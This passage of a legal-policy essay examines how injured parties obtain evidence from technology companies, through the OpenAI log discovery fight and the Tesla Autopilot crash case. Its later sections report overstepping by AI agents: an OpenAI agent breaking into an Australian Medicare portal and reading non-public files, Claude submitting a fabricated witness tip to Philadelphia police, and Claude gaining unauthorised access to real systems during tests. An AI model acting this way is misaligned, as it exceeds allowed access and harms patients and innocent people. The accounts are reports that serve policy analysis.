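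In November 2024 the publishers lost part of their work, after their lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). The publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results on one of the machines. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly storing its searches, and the Times only had to run them again.

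Wang does not appear to have ruled on who was at fault. Even by OpenAI's account, the publishers lost their results because of one change to a machine they did not run. A family whose expert tested a chatbot on the developer's machines would face the same risk. A judge could reduce it by ordering the developer to back up the expert's work.

The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, and the company produced results about nine months after the September hearing. The publishers now say that OpenAI had already searched for their articles, in an internal project called Giraffe, before sending the publishers to the sandbox. If so, most of the travel was unnecessary. The authors in the class action also accuse OpenAI of destroying data sets of books, and planned a separate motion about it. The publishers can use the articles they found to show that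 OpenAI copied their work, but tracing a particular answer to a particular text is harder.

### The order to keep chats that users had deleted

While the publishers were searching the training data, OpenAI kept deleting conversations. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers allege OpenAI destroyed roughly a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. They also argue that the deleted chats were the most likely to help them, since someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall has a reason to delete the evidence.

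Wang refused to issue a wholesale preservation order in January 2025, but on May 13 told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The presiding district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June despite OpenAI's privacy objections, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). In October Wang ended the requirement for most chats deleted after September 26, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

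For about four and a half months, the order covered deleted chats from people who had nothing to do with the case. One of them may have been Stein-Erik Soelberg, who died in August 2025. The order should have preserved any chats he deleted that summer, but his mother's estate would still need a judge's permission to see them.

That assumes OpenAI obeyed the order, which the publishers deny. They rely on Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. By their account of his testimony, OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang referred to "an ongoing issue about how and whether" the company had complied, but this was not a finding of non-compliance.

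### How the parties arrived at 20 million

OpenAI compresses older conversations for long-term storage and can then search them only by a few details, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of them, as OpenAI (2025) explained in a November objection. Both sides therefore agreed to work from a sample.

The publishers and OpenAI disagreed on how large the sample of conversations should be. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number. In August they picked the conversations from a list that showed only metadata, and OpenAI began to unpack them and remove identifying details.

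In October the parties disagreed about what the sample was for. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI said it had offered only to search them and hand over the relevant ones. Wang (2025), in *Order*, found on November 7 that it did not matter whether they had made a deal. She ruled that OpenAI had to produce everything because it had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order would fail to protect its users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a full sample of five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge in that case did not have to weigh users' privacy against a demand for the logs.

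Wang refused to reconsider on December 3. The next day she told OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors, who had not filed a motion of their own. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026.

### OpenAI's objections and the judges' answers

De-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI (2025) argued in its December objection that the process was not designed to remove private information that does not identify anyone. A stranger who read a user's description of their debts, immigration status and the town they live in would learn a lot about them, and someone who knows the user might recognise them. OpenAI also asked why the Times's own chats with AI tools, which Wang had refused to order the newspaper to hand over, deserved more protection than those of people outside the lawsuit.

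Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were "sincere" but relied on three safeguards. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists them as the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. OpenAI says it added controls that stop the Times from copying or printing conversations unrelated to the case. Stein found that Wang had given privacy enough weight, partly because users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI.

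The argument over relevance was more evenly balanced. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to involve their articles, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed to find these with search terms and software that looks for runs of words matching an article. For the rest, it offered labels describing the conversations instead of their text.

The judges replied that conversations without any copied text could still bear on fair use. That is reasonable, because if OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that do not compete with newspapers, the publishers are entitled to test that claim against ordinary conversations. But it is less clear why they needed the full text of nearly 20 million conversations rather than labels and a smaller sample to check the labels against. Stein acknowledged that Wang had not explicitly said why she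 rejected the search proposal, but he upheld her order because OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. He was reviewing the order for clear legal or factual error, so he found it permissible without deciding whether it struck the best balance.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that the users received no notice and had no say. The article refers to 20 million people, but the sample consists of conversations, and some users probably account for several. Their only advocate was OpenAI, which had its own reasons for keeping the logs from the publishers. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called its concern "simply a pretext". But a company can raise a valid objection for selfish reasons, and a judge who suspects the motive could appoint an independent lawyer to speak for the users.

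### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. In January Wang called the number mind-boggling and the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. According to the publishers, it still hid many mentions of their names and web addresses, which anyone looking for their articles would search for.

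OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". Whoever decides how strongly to de-identify evidence also decides what it can prove. Strong redaction could do more damage in an injury case, because a tool would first black out ages, dates, places and the names of relatives. Those details would also show that a chatbot had information that its user was 16, with parents in the next room.

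### What a random sample can and cannot find

Sources differ on what share of the logs the sample of 20 million represents. The National Law Review (2026) gives 0.5%, while Wang's December order gives 0.05%. The lower figure implies a total of 40 billion logs, which matches the court's description of "tens of billions", whereas 0.5% would imply only 4 billion.

If ChatGPT gave a certain dangerous answer once in every million conversations, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples, and 95% of samples would contain between 12 and 29. That would be enough to prove that the behaviour exists and to estimate that it had happened about 40,000 times in 40 billion conversations. A sample this size can miss rarer behaviour. If the answer appeared once in every 20 million conversations, the full set would contain about 2,000 examples, but more than a third of samples would contain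 none.

Any particular conversation has a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, of being in the sample. A heavy user with 1,000 conversations would have a 39% chance of at least one being included, but it would almost certainly not be the one that mattered. Even if the right conversation were there, the family might not recognise it without the names. The sample covers only December 2022 to November 2024, so it cannot contain Adam Raine's conversations from the last months of his life or those for which OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

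A sample like this therefore suits a claim about a pattern, such as how often ChatGPT repeats news articles, and is nearly useless for reconstructing one person's conversations. It could still help an injured person prove general causation or a design defect, by showing how often the model answers suicidal messages with a referral to help and how often with something worse. For that purpose, the lawyers should sample users at random rather than conversations. The Raines' theory is about the effect of months of use, and a sample that contains, on average, half a conversation from a user who had a thousand cannot show how that user changed over time. Complete histories from a few thousand users could, but they would be much harder to de-identify.

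Even for patterns, the sample is limited by the set it came from. That set left out temporary and deleted chats, which probably contain more of the relevant behaviour, whether users are avoiding a paywall or hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents. OpenAI also replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, these replacements make up about 9% of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10%. They say the replacements made the sample less representative, leaving too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched a news page from the web to answer a question.

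### The dispute over what OpenAI could search

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles. They are therefore better evidence of what the model did without the filter. Microsoft had separately agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its chatbot, Copilot.

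The publishers say that 78 million of those conversations had been in OpenAI's systems since June 2023, already de-identified and searchable. Monaco had earlier sworn that OpenAI could not search a large set of logs for particular content, and that an engineer would need a long time to build a way to do so. Wang found that Monaco's first session of questioning had failed, partly because OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" it, and she ordered a second. The publishers say that in the second session, in April 2026, Monaco admitted that the company could search such logs and had built the collection. The period for gathering facts had by then been over for more than two months, counting from the January deadline, or for six weeks by the publishers' count.

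In May, OpenAI said the 78 million conversations had been available on the training data machine for over a year. The publishers do not believe this was an honest disclosure. If OpenAI's statement is true, they had access to the evidence they were fighting for and did not know it. This is a risk whenever a developer opens a huge archive without a guide to its contents.

In their July 2026 motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to accept as proven that ChatGPT systematically reproduces their articles. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In March, Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions. There seems to be no ruling yet on this one, and the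 accusations of deliberate concealment remain unproven.

The motion relies on a rule that could matter to anyone whose evidence a developer has deleted. When a party disobeys a discovery order, the rule lets a judge treat disputed facts as established, and the publishers cite decisions that applied it to mere negligence. An adverse inference over lost electronic records, by contrast, requires proof of intent. If a court ordered a developer early on to preserve one user's conversations and the developer deleted them anyway, the user's family might therefore be able to ask the judge to treat what the conversations would have proved as established, without having to show that anyone meant to destroy evidence.

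### The price of access

The publishers first asked for conversation logs in May 2024 and received a usable set 20 months later. They count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. OpenAI filed its request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in September 2026. The court had still not decided fair use in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), so no judge had yet used the logs to decide whether OpenAI's copying was lawful.

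OpenAI says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence. The publishers say their lawyers and experts spent hundreds, if not thousands, of hours on the log sample alone. The New York Times Company reported in its accounts that litigation over generative AI cost it $10.8 million in 2024, before the dispute over the sample began.

The possible award justifies that spending. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, and copyright law sets minimum damages of $750 for each work infringed. If every work qualified, the total would exceed $8 billion. Federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the amount at stake, so the size of the claim also affects what a judge will order. A family suing over one death could not use the amount at stake to justify a demand for 20 million logs. But the same rules also require judges to consider each side's access to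 the information, which favours a claimant whose opponent holds all of it.

### What carries over to an injured person

The judges' reasoning helps individuals more than the scale of the case suggests. If a court can order disclosure of 20 million strangers' conversations, a developer will struggle to argue that privacy forbids giving a family's lawyers the conversations of one dead relative. The family also doesn't need any of the technology the publishers fought over, because a developer can look up one user's account without searching billions of logs for a phrase. Judge Kahn, for example, gave OpenAI four days to hand over the chats of Jane Doe's former boyfriend.

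Legal fees are a smaller obstacle than the Times's bills suggest, at least in the United States, where lawyers in injury cases usually take a share of the award instead of charging by the hour. But such a lawyer has to believe that the case can win, and may not take it if only the developer has the evidence. The publishers avoided this problem because they could type prompts into ChatGPT, attach the answers to their complaint and sue before seeing any logs. OpenAI says the Times manipulated its prompts to get those answers, which were still enough to start the case. A bereaved family cannot recreate a conversation that depended on months of earlier messages and on a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

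If a family also wanted evidence of a pattern, the protective order would keep it from simply using the publishers' sample, so it would have to ask its own judge for a new one. OpenAI could still object to the cost and the intrusion, but it could hardly claim that the task was impossible after producing 20 million conversations once.

Deleted conversations also did less harm to the publishers' case than they would to an individual's. When OpenAI deleted a conversation from the publishers' sample, it replaced it with another, and the publishers could still use the sample to estimate how often ChatGPT repeats news articles. A parent trying to prove what ChatGPT told their son on the night he died needs that specific conversation, and its deletion would end the case.

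## Benavides v. Tesla: crash data recovered by the claimants' expert

For more than a year, Tesla told the claimants in a Florida lawsuit that it did not have the most important record of the crash. The claimants found a copy in a computer that the police had removed from the wreck. They had this second place to look because the product in their case was a car.

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot uses software that interprets camera images and other sensor readings to steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it, and his car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo,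 suffered severe injuries. Her sister Neima sued Tesla on behalf of the estate in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. McGee settled with them separately.

### Where the copies went

After the crash, the Autopilot computer packed video and sensor data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company over the mobile network. Electrek (2025), whose coverage is hostile to Tesla, reports that the upload happened within about three minutes of the crash, based on the trial transcript. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an "augmented" video showing what the system detected and where it planned to steer.

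The police had the first chance to recover the snapshot. In June 2019, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the Autopilot computer and the car's central screen unit to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. According to *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026), the technician normally handled damaged batteries and had no training in forensic recovery. The technician later swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it. Powering up the computer starts automatic processes that can overwrite deleted files. Riso closed his investigation without the snapshot, and the Highway Patrol kept the hardware.

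The claimants began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what followed. Tesla found some logs and video from the forward-facing camera, but concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any augmented video that existed, and in May the company said it had no more log data. The claimants obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol in August, and both sides inspected them on October 30. Tesla extracted more logs from them but no snapshot. The claimants' experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it after the crash.

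A hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart, found the crash data. Kushner reports that a former Secret Service cybersecurity specialist checked each step of the extraction and made identical copies for the parties. The hacker did not testify, but a forensic engineer, Alan Moore, gave evidence at the trial. These precautions let Tesla examine the same data and made it harder to dismiss the discovery as an anonymous hacker's work.

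### What the recovered data could prove

Before the trial, the two sides agreed on much of what had happened in the car. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) treated it as undisputed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision. But McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding a 45-mile-an-hour limit, and he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

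In the augmented video, the system detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour a car covers 91 feet a second, so the system detected the vehicle less than two seconds before impact. Drivers usually need about a second and a half to react, so a warning at that point would have left McGee almost no time to brake. The claimants also said the logs would prove Tesla's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. If so, the logs may be better evidence than the video for the claim that an earlier warning could have helped.

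The claimants argued that the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system, checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and limited emergency braking to obstacles in the car's lane. The snapshot was most useful for the braking claim, because it showed that the car had detected the Tahoe and still did not stop. But a car that detects an obstacle is not necessarily designed to brake for it. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and Moore acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

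Older records mattered more to the argument about driver attention. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", temporary lockouts from Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often got round them by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Like the flags on Adam Raine's messages, these records can show that a company's system had recorded a problem before anyone died.

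Tesla used the recovered data too. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called it "amazingly helpful" in his opening statement because, in his view, it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. In response to the claim that it should have given better warnings, Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that other warnings would not have changed what McGee did, because he had never read the owner's manual and had ignored the alerts he received. The claimants replied that the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged people to expect too much of Autopilot.

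The data could not show whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Missy Cummings, an expert for the claimants, conceded that a definite answer would be "speculative". The Raines face the same difficulty in proving causation. But McGee survived and could testify that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, whereas in a suicide case nobody can ask the user how much he relied on the system.

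### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $129 million: $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

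Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Business groups backed Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding one safety technology without adding others. They also warned that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for threats that don't exist. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse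 the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

### What the court found about the missing file

Tesla says it made an honest mistake. Its staff searched the indexes for the Autopilot computer's identification number and for the trip, found neither, and assumed the car had not sent the snapshot. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. David Shoemaker, an Autopilot manager at Tesla, testified that the most plausible explanation was that someone there had deleted the data, probably as part of a large batch. His explanation is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that the file was on its servers all along, unless the deletion removed only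 an index entry or one of several copies.

The claimants accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Bloom to enter judgment against the company without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. In April 2025 she refused both requests because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She attributed the delay to a "negligent failure" to find the data and ordered Tesla to pay the claimants' related legal and expert costs.

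Bloom's decision suggests that claimants may not be able to rely on a developer's carelessness to fill a gap in their proof. She refused to treat as established a fact that would decide the case, even though Tesla had wrongly said for more than a year that it did not have the file. The news publishers suing OpenAI cite rulings in which courts did treat disputed facts as established after mere negligence.

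She also reasoned that the delay had not damaged the claimants' case, since they had all the data three months before the trial. But they had it because they had recovered it themselves. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computer away, the loss would have hurt them much more, yet a penalty would have been harder to obtain, because they would have had no obvious way to prove that Tesla had ever received the snapshot.

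The jury made no separate finding about the missing file. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla says this argument inflamed the jury and explains the size of the award. That may be true, but we can't tell from the division of fault and the damages what persuaded the jurors.

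### Why a chatbot leaves no wreck to search

For five years the Highway Patrol stored a computer that its investigator had been unable to read, until a hobbyist managed to read it. A chatbot that runs on the developer's servers usually leaves no comparable record elsewhere. The user's phone displays the conversation, but examining the phone could not recover OpenAI's safety scores or the exact model version. The Tesla snapshot was valuable because it recorded what the system had detected and how it responded, and with a chatbot only the developer holds that information. The main exception is a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer, where the developer may have no record at all.

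Even with cars, physical access to the hardware may soon not be enough to recover crash data. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the day of purchase. He says the data is in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract, so a claimant needs a way to read the data as well as a copy of it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

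### Event recorders as a model for AI

Many cars also carry an event data recorder, a simpler device that stores a few seconds of information around a crash. American federal rules do not require manufacturers to install one. If a manufacturer does, the recorder must capture data such as speed, braking and accelerator use, and the manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but its rules reserve the data for national authorities studying accidents. Where a car has a recorder, the American rules therefore do more to help an injured person read the data.

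Germany has gone further for cars with automated driving functions. The car must record the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. If someone needs that information for a claim after an accident, the car's owner must arrange for them to receive it.

An ordinary event recorder would have captured McGee's speed and his foot on the accelerator, both of which helped Tesla, but not that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe. A recorder for AI would have a similar gap if it stored only the conversation. It would also need to store the model version, the developer's instructions, any memories about the user that the model drew on, the safety scores at the time, and any action by the system or an employee. Most of this is text and numbers, which take up little space. The recorder would not have to store the model itself, as long as the developer kept a working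 copy of each version. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but that category does not cover every chatbot.

Deciding when the recorder should save its data is harder. A car's recorder keeps overwriting its data until a crash, when it locks the last few seconds. A chatbot has no comparable event to trigger saving, and its developer may not hear of a death for months. A high risk score from the safety system could serve as the trigger, but OpenAI's system allegedly missed the danger in Adam Raine's last photograph. The recorder would therefore have to respond to any serious flag by locking the user's whole recent history and the messages that follow. This would have worked in Adam's case, because the system had allegedly flagged earlier messages with high confidence. For people whose conversations never raise a flag, only a minimum retention period would help, and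 it would have to be long enough for a family to learn of the chats and find a lawyer.

Such a record would intrude much further into private life than a few seconds of driving data. A developer could limit the intrusion by giving an independent body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The body could not read the conversations, but it could confirm that a record had existed and that the developer had produced it unchanged. In the Tesla case, the confirmation of receipt stored in the car similarly disproved the company's statement that the snapshot had never arrived. But a fingerprint cannot restore a deleted conversation. To recover one, as the claimants recovered the crash data from the Autopilot computer, a family would need a full copy outside the developer's control, perhaps encrypted so that opening it required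 the user's key or a court order.

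## The Medicare portal breach: harm the victim is not told about

The claimants in the lawsuits so far knew they had lost something, even when they lacked the records to prove why. A person might never find out that an AI system had read their medical file. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Eighty-three days later, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

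The breach seems to have done little direct damage, and no patient is known to have a claim. But a national government with its own cyber security agencies learned of the breach only because the developer chose to disclose it, and a patient would have been much less able to discover it.

### From the breach to the announcement

In late November the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the early sequence of events from them. The table uses Australian dates.

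| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent, which is researching medical spending, enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address that takes security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
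| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
| By September 24 | The government makes the breach public |
| November 10 | The government publishes 18 recommendations from a review, but not the review's findings |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording it, then used the ordinary channel for reporting weaknesses in the agency's systems. That channel suits a researcher who has spotted a flaw, but not a company whose own agent has exploited one. The government then took another nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office.

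### What the government could check for itself

According to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026), OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had reached patients' personal details. The company's email to Services Australia also said that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, or deleted any data.

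The government's public statements do not mention telling any patients about the breach. This would be expected if the agent saw only totals, because a count of how many people claimed for a scan normally identifies nobody. But *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government also said some of the files were not public. The contents of those files remain undisclosed.

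Services Australia could check part of OpenAI's account without OpenAI's help. Its staff confirmed the weakness within five days of the email. If the agency had kept its server logs since June, they should also show which requests the agent made. The fullest record is probably OpenAI's transcript of the run, which would list the agent's steps and what it received in return. OpenAI offered to provide "supporting evidence", but it is unclear whether the agency received the whole transcript or a summary. In late September investigators were still working out what the agent had done. Albanese suggested that the full review was being kept secret for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government verified the claim about patient records or accepted it without checking.

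Suppose the files had included one patient's psychiatric prescriptions. Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but they must prove that it was intentional or reckless. OpenAI would hold the evidence of what it expected from this agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of its public models. The patient must also normally sue within a year of learning of the invasion and within three years of its occurrence. Unless a court extended the time, the right to sue could expire before the patient learned of the invasion. Australia is outside the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, but the remedy would still be illusory for a patient who did not know to use it.

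### A false tip in Philadelphia

An agent can also cause harm that looks like a person's doing. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model submitted a false tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page.

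The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The company says it did so as soon as it completed its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip, which their system had marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

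If an officer had read the tip and questioned a man who matched the description, that man would have had no reason to suspect that an AI developer was involved. The name and contact fields were blank, so the tip looked like it came from an anonymous witness. The man's lawyer could have demanded every document the police held without finding Anthropic's name in any of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several such incidents and called their real-world impact minimal. Anthropic said it had notified each government agency involved, but it did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, someone whose records one of these organisations holds cannot tell from the report that it concerns them.

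### Most of the delay came before anyone knew

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to report it. Incident-reporting laws usually count the deadline from the day the developer discovers the incident. A limit of 15 days from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by about two weeks and made no difference in Philadelphia.

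Even a developer that looks for incidents can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic noticed that the scan had left out some transcripts, and it then found a fourth case, from January. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

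The January case surfaced about seven months late, and it surfaced because the company was preparing for an outside review. A duty to report incidents would therefore do little for victims unless developers also had to search for incidents and keep transcripts long enough to do so. Preferably, someone independent would check how thoroughly they had searched.

### Whom a developer must tell

Three legal schemes might seem to cover a case like the Medicare breach, but none would have made OpenAI tell a patient.

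| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who must hear, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, in force since February 2018 | The organisation that holds the personal information | A breach likely to cause someone serious harm | The privacy regulator and the people at risk, as soon as practicable; the organisation has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
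| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of the models trained with the most computing power | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | The national regulator, normally within 15 days of becoming aware; sooner after a death or a major disruption |

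The Australian scheme is the only one of the three that requires anyone to tell the injured person, but the duty falls on the organisation that held the data when the breach occurred. If the agent had read patient records, Services Australia would have had to warn the patients, but it did not know about the breach until September. OpenAI knew by August 12, and the scheme did not require it to tell Services Australia. Even after the email arrived, Services Australia might have needed OpenAI's transcript to work out which patients to contact.

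SB 53 makes the developer responsible for reporting, but it covers few incidents. Most of its categories require a death, a bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that copied a million medical files without physically hurting anyone, or the suicide of a single chatbot user. Reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

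The EU's definition of a serious incident is more useful to individuals. It includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a leak of medical data. But the reporting duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems on the European market, and the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents happened during the developers' own runs. The article's original start date was August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for most of these systems, so the article covers little in practice yet. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Neither article requires the developer to tell the person harmed.

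There are good reasons to report to a regulator first. A developer may not know whose names are in a file its agent opened, and having an employee check would expose the private data a second time. A regulator can also separate trivial incidents from serious ones before anyone is alarmed. But patients benefit only if the regulator or the organisation that held the data must then warn them.

The missing step is a duty on the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, promptly and with enough detail to identify the people affected. Those people could then be notified under Australia's existing scheme. This duty would not help the man in the Philadelphia example, since the police hold no list of people whom a false tip might hurt. But the police could mark the tip as false wherever they had stored or shared it, and tell anyone they had questioned because of it.

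### What governments have asked for since

Australia had planned to regulate AI mainly through existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and share information, according to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*. After the breach, the government announced a dedicated regulator that could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber security incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says the new laws could start in 2027.

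The review's third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, but accepting this one commits it only to considering such reporting. The published plans concern notice to the government, which in this case was also the victim. If the victim were a private hospital or a patient, notifying the government would not be the same as notifying the victim.

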